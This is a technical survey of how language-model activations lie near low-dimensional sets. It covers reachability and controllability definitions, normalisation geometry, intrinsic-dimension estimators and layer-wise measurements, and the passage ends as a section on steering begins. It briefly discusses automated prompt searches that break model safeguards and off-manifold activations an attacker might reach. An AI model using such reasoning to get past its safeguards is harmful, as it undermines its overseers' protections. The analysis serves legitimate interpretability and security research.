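# Low-dimensional manifolds of reachable activations in language models, and what they imply for control

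## What an internal state is and what it means to reach one

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of it. To do this, it computes vectors, which are ordered lists of a few thousand numbers each. These vectors are the model's activations, or internal states. The vectors that arise on ordinary text lie close to curved sets with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have coordinates. This matters to anyone who wants to control a model or know who else can. A user can choose the prompt, a model can continue from its own earlier output, and a researcher with access to the program can overwrite the vectors while it runs. All three change the internal state, but they cannot all produce the same states.

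### From text to vectors

Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 128,256 of them. The program splits its input into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. Then come the layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, write the step as

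$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the vector on arrival at layer $l$ and $F_l$ is that layer's computation. One kind of layer computation, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens; another works on each token by itself. Because layers add to the vector and never replace it, a single running vector passes from bottom to top at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

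An activation is identified by its layer and token position. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) fix a layer and write the activation at position $i$ as $r_i = F(r_{<i}, s_i; \Theta)$. It depends on the activations at earlier positions, the current token $s_i$ and the model's weights $\Theta$, but not on later tokens. A single vector is therefore only part of the computation's state. Two runs can have the same vector at one position and different vectors at the next, because the next activation also depends on the earlier positions.

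The number of coordinates in an activation is the ambient dimension, written $d$. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) gives it as 4,096 for Llama 3 8B, a model often used in this research.

### Dimension, flat and curved

A circle in three-dimensional space illustrates the other geometric terms. It consists of the points $(\cos t, \sin t, 0)$ for $t$ from 0 to $2\pi$. Each point has three coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 3. The angle $t$ alone locates a point on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

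A third count, the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains the set, lies between the intrinsic dimension and the dimension of the surrounding space. A linear subspace is a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, that contains all sums and multiples of its members. For the circle, the smallest one is the horizontal plane, so the count is 2. If we bend the circle up and down like the rim of a potato crisp, so that its points become $(\cos t, \sin t, \tfrac12\cos 2t)$, one number still locates a point, but no plane contains the curve and the linear count rises to 3. Principal component analysis, a common method that finds orthogonal directions accounting for the variance in a set of points, would find three directions here. On curved data, a count of flat directions can therefore be well above the intrinsic dimension.

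A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up. A short arc of the circle is nearly a straight line segment, and a small patch of a sphere is nearly a piece of a plane. Curvature is the rate at which the set turns away from that flat approximation; for a circle of radius $r$ it is $1/r$. Curvature matters for arithmetic on activations because averaging points on a curved set can give a point off the set, which doesn't happen on a flat one. For example, $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$ both lie on the circle, but their average is the origin, which is a full radius away from every point on it.

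### Three sets of states

The literature often runs together three sets of vectors. The largest is the set of all vectors with $d$ coordinates, which mathematicians write $\mathbb{R}^d$. (Even this is an idealisation. Activations on a computer are finite-precision numbers, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attaches to theorems of this kind.)

Inside it lies the prompt-reachable set: every activation that the unmodified model produces, at a given layer, on some sequence of tokens. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $K$ the greatest length of input that the model accepts, the set is

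$$\{\, r(s) : s \in \mathcal{V}^{\le K} \,\},$$

with $r(s)$ for the activation at the last token of the sequence $s$. There are only finitely many sequences, so there are only finitely many such points. They are numerous all the same. With a vocabulary of $10^4$ tokens and a limit of $10^3$ tokens, modest sizes by current standards, there are $10^{4000}$ sequences of full length.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations. For any two prompts, the weights that make their activations coincide form a set of zero volume. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary training does not move them into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no coincidences. However, the proof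 assumes real-valued activations, and hardware stores them with finite precision. An activation in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 coordinates, which at 16 bits each allows $2^{131{,}072}$ different vectors. A token from the model's vocabulary carries just under 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 7,800 tokens than available vectors, and some of those prompts must share one. Nikolaou and colleagues also name low-precision storage as a way to produce collisions, but their tests are the better guide for prompts that people actually write.

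The activation manifold, by contrast, is an approximation that researchers fit to data. They run a model on ordinary text, collect the activations at one layer and look for a smooth, low-dimensional set that passes close to most of them. The result depends on the text, the layer and how close the set has to pass. Strictly speaking, a finite set of points has dimension zero, so any higher figure describes how the points are arranged at a coarser scale, as dots on paper can trace out a circle. Researchers use the term "manifold" loosely. Mishra and colleagues apply it to the prompt-reachable set, although their argument depends on that set being a countable collection of points with gaps everywhere between them.

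A toy example shows how the set of reachable activations differs from the activation manifold. Suppose a model's activations had only three coordinates, and ten thousand ordinary sentences gave activations within 0.01 of the unit circle in the horizontal plane. The circle would be the activation manifold. Suppose also that one string of random characters gave the activation $(0, 0, 5)$. This point is reachable, since a string of tokens produces it, but it is off-manifold because it lies about five units from the circle. Conversely, a point exactly on the circle between two neighbouring activations is on the manifold, but most likely no prompt produces it exactly.

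Some real strings may behave like the random one in the toy example, but only measuring the activations on a particular string can show whether it does. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) estimate that the internet holds around $10^{10}$ tokens of text, and call the share of meaningful sentences among all possible ones infinitesimal. They also hold that gibberish puts a well-trained model "out of distribution", outside the conditions for which it was trained. If so, there is good reason to expect strange activations, because training adjusts the weights to predict ordinary text and doesn't require the activations on a senseless string to fall near the same surface. But Soatto and colleagues argue this without measuring it, and a model might also map many kinds of nonsense to an unremarkable region.

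Researchers differ on whether to count meaningless strings. Soatto and colleagues confine their main results to meaningful sentences. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, include meaningless strings because people who build systems have to deal with them. Including them seems right for questions of security, because automated searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards swap tokens one at a time for whatever works, whether or not the result is readable.

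### Reachable and controllable

The terms come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs can bring a system to a desired condition. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, adapt its definitions to generative models. Let $x_0$ be the starting state, for instance the conversation so far, and $\mathcal{U}$ the collection of permitted inputs. Write $\mathcal{U}^t$ for all series of $t$ such inputs, and $y_t(x_0, u)$ for the quantity measured at the end of one such series $u$. The reachable set is

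$$\mathcal{R}_t(x_0) = \{\, y_t(x_0, u) : u \in \mathcal{U}^t \,\}.$$

In words: all the values that some permitted series of inputs brings about from this one start. Controllability asks for more. A system is controllable on a set of targets $\mathcal{Y}'$ if, for some $t$,

$$\mathcal{Y}' \subseteq \mathcal{R}_t(x_0) \quad \text{for every starting state } x_0.$$

(Cheng and colleagues print an equals sign in place of the inclusion, but their wording only asks that every target be within reach.) The controllable set is thus what remains when one intersects the reachable sets of all the starting states, and a single awkward start can shrink it to nothing. For that reason they also define a softer version. Let $\mu(y)$ be the share of starting states from which $y$ is reachable. The $\alpha$-controllable set is

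$$\mathcal{C}^{\alpha}_t = \{\, y \mid \mu(y) \ge 1-\alpha \,\}.$$

In their example, a conversation has four possible openings, and the user asks for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. If the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four openings, those lengths make up the $\alpha$-controllable set for $\alpha = 0.25$. None of them would meet the strict definition, which requires a length to be reachable from all four openings.

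Bhargava and colleagues measure reachability on a data set of starting texts paired with target outputs. They call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that data set if, for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs, some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce the target.

These definitions have little content without limits on what counts as reachable. If the user may type the target output themselves, every output is reachable, so Bhargava and colleagues set that case aside as trivial. Randomness causes a similar problem. Models usually draw the next token at random from the probabilities they compute, and if the randomness is set high enough, any sequence of tokens has some chance of appearing. Soatto and colleagues therefore also define a reachable set that includes only sentences with a probability above a threshold $\theta$. A claim that a model "can be brought to"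 some output is incomplete without the permitted inputs, the starting states and the probability that counts as success.

These papers mostly measure properties of the output, such as its wording, length or formality, but the definitions work for any quantity, including the activation at a chosen layer. If the permitted inputs are token sequences and the starting context is empty, the reachable set of activations is the prompt-reachable set.

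The first of the three ways to move a state is to choose the input, which can reach the prompt-reachable set and nothing outside it. The second is the model's own computation as it generates text. Bhargava and colleagues describe a conversation as a sequence in which each new token comes from either the user or the model, and a token's origin doesn't affect the formula for the next activation. A user who pasted in the text a model generated would therefore produce the same state. However long a model reasons in words, it stays inside the prompt-reachable set, though it may well reach parts of that set that no user would have thought to look for.

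Direct editing is the exception. A researcher who may add any vector to an activation $r$ can turn it into any target $r^*$ by adding $r^* - r$. At the edited layer every vector is then reachable from every start, and controllability in the formal sense comes for free. What the later layers make of a vector that no text would have put there is a separate matter, and steering experiments, in which researchers add a fixed vector while the model runs, are largely about that. (Further training also changes behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues list it among the means of control. It alters the weights, however, and so replaces the prompt-reachable set with another one instead of moving a state within it.)

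### One restriction that holds exactly

Some limits on activations follow from the architecture alone, whatever the text. The clearest comes from normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to keep training stable. The usual form today is RMS normalisation, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper substitute for an older method. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

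$$\tilde x = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac1d \sum_i x_i^2}}.$$

For $x = (3, 0, 4)$, the squares are 9, 0 and 16, their mean is $25/3 \approx 8.33$, and the square root of that mean is about 2.89. Dividing $x$ by this root gives roughly $(1.04, 0, 1.39)$, which has length $\sqrt3$. The vector $(6, 0, 8)$ gives exactly the same result, because the normalization keeps a vector's direction and discards its length. In $d$ dimensions every output has length $\sqrt d$, so all outputs lie on a sphere.

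The model then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight $\gamma_i$, which stretches the sphere along some axes and squeezes it along others. With weights $(2, 1, 0.5)$ the example becomes about $(2.08, 0, 0.69)$. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives the equation of the resulting surface, with a short proof.

 Dividing each coordinate by its weight undoes the stretching, and the squares must then add up to $d$ again:

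$$\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{\gamma_i^2} = d.$$

For the example, $(2.08/2)^2 + (0.69/0.5)^2$ equals 3, up to rounding. An equation of this form describes an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse.

Finlayson and colleagues show that a model's next-token scores also lie on an ellipsoid, because the last normalisation comes just before the unembedding, whose matrix turns one ellipsoid into another. Each model has its own ellipsoid. The group took outputs from four open models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, and measured how far each output lay from each model's ellipsoid. The model that had produced the output was always the nearest, by several orders of magnitude. The measurement could even distinguish the finished Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint saved before it. The ellipsoid would be hard to reconstruct without the weights. An ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$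 unknowns, so reconstructing one in 4,096 dimensions needs 8,394,752 outputs, and the time to fit it grows with the sixth power of $d$.

Real implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero, so the outputs lie very slightly inside the surface. Finlayson and colleagues plotted the output lengths for models of width 64 and 4,096 and found them clustered just below the maximum, more tightly in the larger model. A more important qualification for control is that most current models normalise a copy of the residual stream on its way into each layer and leave the stream itself unnormalised. Zhang and colleagues note that the stream's length can then grow without bound. The sphere and the ellipsoid therefore describe only the normalised copies. Length still matters in the raw stream, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

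Fixing the length of a vector removes only one degree of freedom, so in a 4,096-dimensional space the possible vectors form a surface of 4,095 dimensions, a reduction of about 0.02 per cent. The older method, layer normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes one more. In three dimensions its outputs, before any learned weights, form a circle, but in 4,096 they form a surface of 4,094 dimensions. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of activations on ordinary text are far below both figures.

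Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, found a small example of a restriction that the architecture does not impose. Subtracting the mean removes the part of a vector that points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Models with RMS normalisation skip that subtraction, yet on average their activations have no such part either. This is a regularity of trained models processing text. The rest of the reduction from 4,095 dimensions to the measured dimensions must likewise come from the text and from the weights that training fitted to it.

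## Measuring the dimension of activations layer by layer

Normalisation removes one or two dimensions from activations. To find out how many more dimensions are missing, researchers run text through a model, keep the activations from one layer and estimate the intrinsic dimension of that cloud of points. The cloud typically has around ten thousand points in a 4,096-dimensional space, far too few to trace a surface. The usual estimators therefore use only the distances between neighbouring points.

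### The ratio of two distances

The TwoNN estimator, introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017), estimates the dimension of a point cloud using only the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for each point, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points lie along a line, $r_2$ is often several times $r_1$, but in a space of many dimensions the two are nearly equal, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

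Suppose that the points cover a $d$-dimensional set evenly, at least out to the second neighbour. A ball of radius $r$ then has a volume proportional to $r^d$. The ball of radius $r_2$ contains exactly one other point, the nearest neighbour, and that point is equally likely to lie anywhere inside. The chance that it lies within the smaller radius $r_2/\mu$ is the ratio of the two volumes, $\mu^{-d}$. This is also the chance that the observed ratio is $\mu$ or more, so the ratio has the cumulative distribution

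$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \mu \ge 1.$$

In two dimensions, 83 per cent of the ratios exceed 1.1; in twenty dimensions, only 15 per cent do. Neither the density of the points nor the number of coordinates appears in the formula. (Facco and colleagues derive it a little differently, from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.)

To estimate $d$, we choose the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating $F$ gives the density $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$. If we treat $N$ points as independent, the logarithm of their joint density is

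$$N \ln d - (d+1)\sum_{i=1}^N \ln \mu_i,$$

and its derivative with respect to $d$, which is $N/d - \sum \ln\mu_i$, vanishes at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \ln \mu_i}.$$

If five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.03, 1.08 and 1.04, the logarithms are 0.0198, 0.0488, 0.0296, 0.0770 and 0.0392, which add up to 0.2143. Dividing 5 by this sum gives an estimated dimension of about 23. With only five points, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 8 to 48. With 10,000 points, the statistical error shrinks to about 1 per cent of the estimate, if the assumptions hold.

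Facco and colleagues rewrite the distribution as $-\ln(1-F(\mu)) = d \ln \mu$, plot the left side against $\ln\mu$ and estimate $d$ as the slope of a straight line through the origin. A few very large ratios can spoil the fit. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the slope was 6.05 with all the points included and 22.16 without the tenth that had the largest ratios. They made this trimming part of the method. On a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the method gave an estimate of 2.01.

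### Other ways of counting

Principal component analysis would find three dimensions in the Swiss roll, a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, because it counts the linear directions in which the whole cloud of points varies. This count can exceed the intrinsic dimension by any amount. For example, the closed curve with the 80 coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 40t, \sin 40t$ is one-dimensional, since the single number $t$ locates any point on it. But for evenly spaced $t$, all the coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so any 40 principal components account for exactly half the variance.

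A figure like that on real activations, such as those from a long chain of reasoning, would therefore be compatible with a low intrinsic dimension but would not be evidence for one, since a shapeless cloud that fills 80 dimensions evenly gives the same figure. It would show that a flat 40-dimensional subspace approximates the set poorly, which matters to anyone who hopes to describe reasoning paths, or keep an edit close to them, with a few dozen fixed directions.

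Other estimators keep the idea of neighbour distances but look further out. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published one in 2004 that uses the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point $x$. With $T_i(x)$ for the distance to the $i$-th of them,

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

This gives one estimate per point, and the user averages them. The method becomes TwoNN when $k=2$ and the logarithms are averaged over all points before the inversion. A larger $k$ makes each point's estimate steadier, but it requires the points to be evenly spread as far as the $k$-th neighbour, and the set may curve over that distance.

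The trouble with looking only at the closest neighbours is noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions, in which a single random number fixes all the coordinates, and added a little noise to each coordinate. The spiral has dimension 1. TwoNN gave 2.99, since at the spacing of nearest neighbours the noise was all there was to measure. They therefore worked out the distribution for more distant neighbours. Their estimator, GRIDE, takes the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour to the distance to the $k$-th. Its density is

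$$f(\mu) = C\,\mu^{-1-(2k-1)d}\,\bigl(\mu^{d}-1\bigr)^{k-1},$$

where the factor $C$, which depends on $d$ and $k$ but not on $\mu$, makes the total probability 1. A computer finds the $d$ that fits best. For $k=1$ the formula reduces to the TwoNN density. Users raise $k$ step by step and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes.

Facco and colleagues had done something similar by thinning out the data, which also increases the distance between neighbours. They took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 further directions. Samples of about a thousand points gave a dimension of 2, and larger samples gave more, because the neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect the estimate. An intrinsic dimension measured this way always depends on the scale of measurement. They call the value at the plateau the number of "soft" directions, those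 in which the data vary appreciably.

### A hump in the middle layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues applied TwoNN to each layer of large transformers, the architecture language models also use, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). They worked mainly with models of protein sequences and images. In the largest protein model, with 3 billion parameters, the estimated dimension rose to about 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to a plateau of 5 to 7 for more than half of the network, and rose again before the output. Smaller protein models had lower peaks, down to about 20, but much the same plateau. In the image models, the estimate peaked at 25 to 32 and then dipped to 22, before rising again in the two larger models. The layers just after the peak were best for recognising what an image showed or which proteins were distantly related.

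Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account for text in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They examined five open models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three collections (books, Wikipedia articles and mixed web text) and split them into batches of 10,000. From each sequence they kept the activation at the last token, the only one that depends on the whole sequence. They then ran GRIDE on every layer and chose $k$ by eye where the dimension estimate plateaued.

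The estimated dimension was on the order of ten in every model. In four of the five, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen back by layer 20. In OPT, this peak came later, between layers 17 and 23. The dimension rose again near the end of the network, to a lower peak except in OLMo, where the second peak was as high as the first. Cheng and colleagues got very similar results with sequences of 128 words in the two models they retested, and the main peak also appeared in a smaller and a larger Pythia.

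Two controls connect the hump with language. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words in each collection before cutting it into sequences, which keeps the frequency of every word but destroys grammar and meaning. The estimates for this text stayed low in all layers. Pythia's developers released versions from throughout training, and the team measured these too. The untrained network had no hump, and the estimates grew in every layer during training. So training spread the activations over more directions, at least at the scale of these measurements, rather than squeezing them from thousands of dimensions into ten.

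Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on each layer. Probes for syntactic and semantic properties did poorly before the hump and fairly well from about its peak onwards. Sequences that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had regrouped them by something other than their surface form. This suggests that the model first represents a sentence's meaning in the layers that form the hump, whereas Valeriani and colleagues had placed the richest representations in the dip that follows. The two groups studied different kinds of data, and one averaged over all positions while the other used the last token, so both may be right about their own models.

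Estimates for smaller models are similar. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates the dimension of the activations at 1 to 3 per cent of the ambient dimension in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 coordinates, that would be about 8 to 23 dimensions.

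For control, the ratio of the surface's dimension to that of the full activation space matters most. Suppose that activations near some point lie close to a 20-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. A vector in a random direction then has on average only $20/4096$ of its squared length along the surface, or about 0.5%. Nearly all of it points away from the activations that ordinary text produces. Whether this picture is reliable depends on how reliable the dimension estimates are.

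### Too few points

In $d$ dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points. For $d=20$ that is 1,048,576 times as many, so halving the scale would take about ten billion sequences instead of 10,000. In practice, nobody gets near the small scales at which it is safe to assume even density. The ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first also changes less with dimension as the dimension grows. Denti and colleagues note that its average is $d/(d-1)$, which is 2 in two dimensions, 1.053 in twenty and 1.0002 in 4,096.

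This biases the estimates downwards. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension and ran both TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator on them. Both estimates were too low, by an amount that grew steeply with the true dimension but hardly changed with the number of surrounding coordinates. Researchers in this field usually respond by calling their figures lower bounds. That is fair, but the argument about random directions needs an upper bound, so a lower bound of ten or twenty supports less than most readers will assume.

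If activations varied by similar amounts in thousands of independent directions, nearest-neighbour ratios would be much closer to 1 than they are. But the estimates can't rule out many further directions in which activations vary by less than the distance between neighbouring samples. A later layer might well respond to these small variations, and a user might be able to produce them on purpose.

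### Which words the sample contains

The choice of text affects dimension estimates. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) first compared activations at nouns and prepositions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Nouns had clearly higher estimates in nearly every layer, as one might expect from their wider range of meanings. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

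The explanation lies in whose neighbours the estimator is comparing. Activations at the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. Let the sample have $N$ activations spread equally over $n$ different words, and let $q$ be the rank of the farther neighbour in the GRIDE ratio ($2k$ in the notation above). As long as $q$ is smaller than $N/n$, the number of occurrences per word, all the neighbours involved can be occurrences of the same word. The estimate then describes how context moves the activation at one fixed word. Once $q$ is well above $N/n$, the neighbours have to come from other words, and the estimate describes how words are arranged relative to each other. The switch begins at

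$$n = \frac{N}{q}.$$

With 10,000 activations and $q=128$, this is about 78 words. The original comparison used around 4 occurrences per noun and 230 per preposition, so the two estimates were of different kinds.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with eleven samples, ranging from a single noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 different nouns, at six values of $q$ between 16 and 512. The switch came where they predicted, with no adjustable parameters, in all eight models tested, and also with the Levina-Bickel estimator. Adding distinct nouns lowered the estimate below the switch and raised it above the switch, until the curve levelled off. They also checked the clustering assumption directly and found that in early and middle layers nearly all of a point's closest neighbours shared its word. In the last layers, the fraction sharing its word fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied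 samples, which is still hundreds of times the fraction expected by chance.

The hump in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, which supports Cheng and colleagues' result. A second, sharper peak in late layers appeared only in samples at the switch, and Osman and colleagues attribute it to the change of regime. The late peak in the earlier study might have a similar explanation, because ordinary text has a few very common last words and many rare ones, so a sample of it mixes the two regimes. This is a guess, since Cheng and colleagues did not analyse that peak.

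Dimension estimates at a fixed word are arguably more useful for judging who can move an activation. In a chat product, the software usually places fixed markers after the user's message, and the reply starts from the activation at the last marker. The user can change the text before that marker but not the marker itself, so a dimension estimated from sequences with thousands of different endings mostly measures variation that the user cannot produce.

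### Can the dimension rise at all?

Schulte and Rügamer have a more radical objection, namely that the hump cannot be a change in intrinsic dimension. They define the dimension at a point $x$ as

$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $P(B(x,r))$ is the probability that an activation falls within distance $r$ of $x$. On a smooth $d$-dimensional set this probability shrinks like $r^d$, and the formula returns $d$. Now apply a function that stretches no distance by more than some fixed factor $L$, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz function. It sends everything within $r$ of $x$ to within $Lr$ of the image of $x$. The image's neighbourhood therefore holds at least as much probability as the original one, and in the limit the dimension can stay the same or fall but not rise. A line drawn through such a function may become a tangled curve, but it won't fill an area.

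The usual components of a neural network are functions of this kind. Standard attention is one only if its inputs are bounded, which a language model's finite vocabulary ensures. The true dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next, but the estimates sometimes increase, both in earlier work and in Schulte and Rügamer's runs with 10,000 Wikipedia passages on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, even for comparing layers.

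This conclusion is too strong for language models. The theorem applies to a layer's complete input and output, and the input includes the activations at all positions, but the measurements use only the last position. At the bottom of the network, the vector at that position depends only on the last token. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, so the vector's dimension can grow without contradicting the theorem, as long as it does not exceed the dimension of the whole sequence's activations in the previous layer. The objection applies fully to image classifiers, where researchers usually measure a layer's entire output.

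Dimension is strictly defined at infinitely small distances, but the estimators work at the distances between sampled points. A sheet of paper a metre square and a tenth of a millimetre thick is strictly three-dimensional, but any estimate from points a centimetre apart will be two. If a layer stretches the thickness ten-thousandfold, the sheet becomes a cube and the estimate rises to three, although the true dimension hasn't changed. On this account, the hump in estimated dimension across layers is a real change in the number of directions with appreciable variation, which Facco and colleagues call "soft" directions.

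Schulte and Rügamer's measurements support this kind of reading. In the early layers of the three language models, all neighbour distances grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For example, distances of 10 and 11 have a ratio of 1.10 and give an estimated dimension of about 10. Adding 10 to each distance lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to about 20. They then measured how evenly the variance is spread over principal components, using the entropy $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th component's share of the variance. This entropy is zero when one component holds all the variance and $\ln m$ when $m$ components hold equal shares. It rose and fell with the GRIDE estimates from layer to layer. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the published profiles as descriptions of that spread, which seems the safest interpretation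 of the hump.

### Is there a manifold?

All the estimators return a dimension whether or not the data lie near a smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before the first layer, lie on such a surface. Around each token they counted how many others lay within a radius $r$ and plotted the count against $r$ on logarithmic scales. On a smooth $d$-dimensional set the count grows like $r^d$, so the plot should be a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested for a fibre bundle, a looser structure that can have extra directions at small scales. On a fibre bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

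| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a single sharp point is enough to stop a set from being a smooth manifold, and passing the test doesn't prove that the set is one. Many of the failures are word fragments or tokens that occur only at the beginning of a word. The result holds only for manifolds that don't bend too sharply, and Robinson and colleagues judged the permitted sharpness from plots of a sample of tokens. A manifold with very high curvature could still pass through all the points. The last two columns of the table are at least as serious a problem for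 the idea of a single dimension, since the median in Llemma is 4,096 at one range of radii and 11 at another.

These findings concern embeddings, not directly the activations in later layers. Mabrok accepts the finding and restricts his own manifold hypothesis to layers 1 and above, where context has entered. Robinson and colleagues argue that context will not always smooth out the irregularities. They prove that for a generic transformer, under conditions on the number of output tokens, the structure of the embeddings carries through to the output. They estimate that 97 output tokens would be enough for Mistral 7B. "Generic" means all but an exceptional set of transformers, and a trained model might be in that set. They leave experiments on this to future work, so it is still open whether the objection, which is firm for embeddings, also holds for activations.

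### From one collection of text to all prompts

Mabrok's hypothesis includes the claim that every activation the model can produce, on any sequence of tokens, lies on a smooth manifold of low dimension. The activation manifold would then contain the prompt-reachable set. Estimates from a sample of text cannot establish this claim, and there are several reasons to doubt that they even support it.

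One limitation is that rare points barely affect the estimates, even though an attacker needs only one unusual prompt. For 10,000 activations in 20 dimensions, the logarithms of the ratios add up to about 500. Ten unusual prompts with ratios near 1.05 add around 0.5 to that sum, so including them changes the estimate by at most 0.1%, wherever in the space they lie. If their ratios are very large, the trimming that Facco and colleagues recommend removes them.

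Dimension is also the wrong quantity for saying how far a set extends. The dimension of a finite collection of surfaces is that of the largest, so a thousand 10-dimensional patches still have dimension 10. They can nevertheless point in a thousand different directions and together touch every part of the space. Cheng and colleagues' shuffled text is a case in point. Its activations had lower estimated dimension than those of ordinary text, but this leaves open whether they lie in the same region or somewhere else entirely. (Low dimension on word salad does at least count against the idea that nonsense scatters activations in all directions.)

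Strictly speaking, the set of activations that prompts of bounded length can reach has dimension zero, because it is finite. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the dimension is also zero when prompts can have any finite length. This doesn't restrict where the activations lie, because a set of dimension zero can have points arbitrarily close to every point in the space. The points in a plane whose coordinates are both fractions are an example. A smooth curve can also pass through any finite set of points in three or more dimensions if it can bend sharply enough. For prompts of bounded length, a one-dimensional manifold therefore satisfies Mabrok's claim for any model, trained or not. The claim is informative only if it limits the manifold's curvature, and that limit would have to hold for prompts nobody has tried.

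A low estimate of dimension from one collection of text describes the region around typical activations on that text, at the scale set by the spacing between samples. It does not bound what all prompts can reach. To find such a bound, researchers would have to search for prompts that drive the activation as far as possible from the fitted surface, and measure that distance. The samples behind the layer profiles came from books, encyclopaedia articles and web pages, in their original order or shuffled, not from such a search.

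## Curves for character counts and weekdays, and steering along them

For a few simple quantities, researchers can find out which changes to a text move an activation along the surface, and what the model would output if they moved the activation there directly. An estimate of the surface's dimension doesn't provide this information, but researchers can get it by varying the quantity and observing where the activation goes. Two such quantities are the position in a line of text and the day of the week. In both cases, the average activations trace out a curve.

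### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model must compute how many characters are already on the line, the document's line width and whether the next word fits. The input doesn't provide this information directly, because tokens are numbers with no lengths attached. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a chosen width, from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku predicted the new breaks with high probability by the third line of a text.

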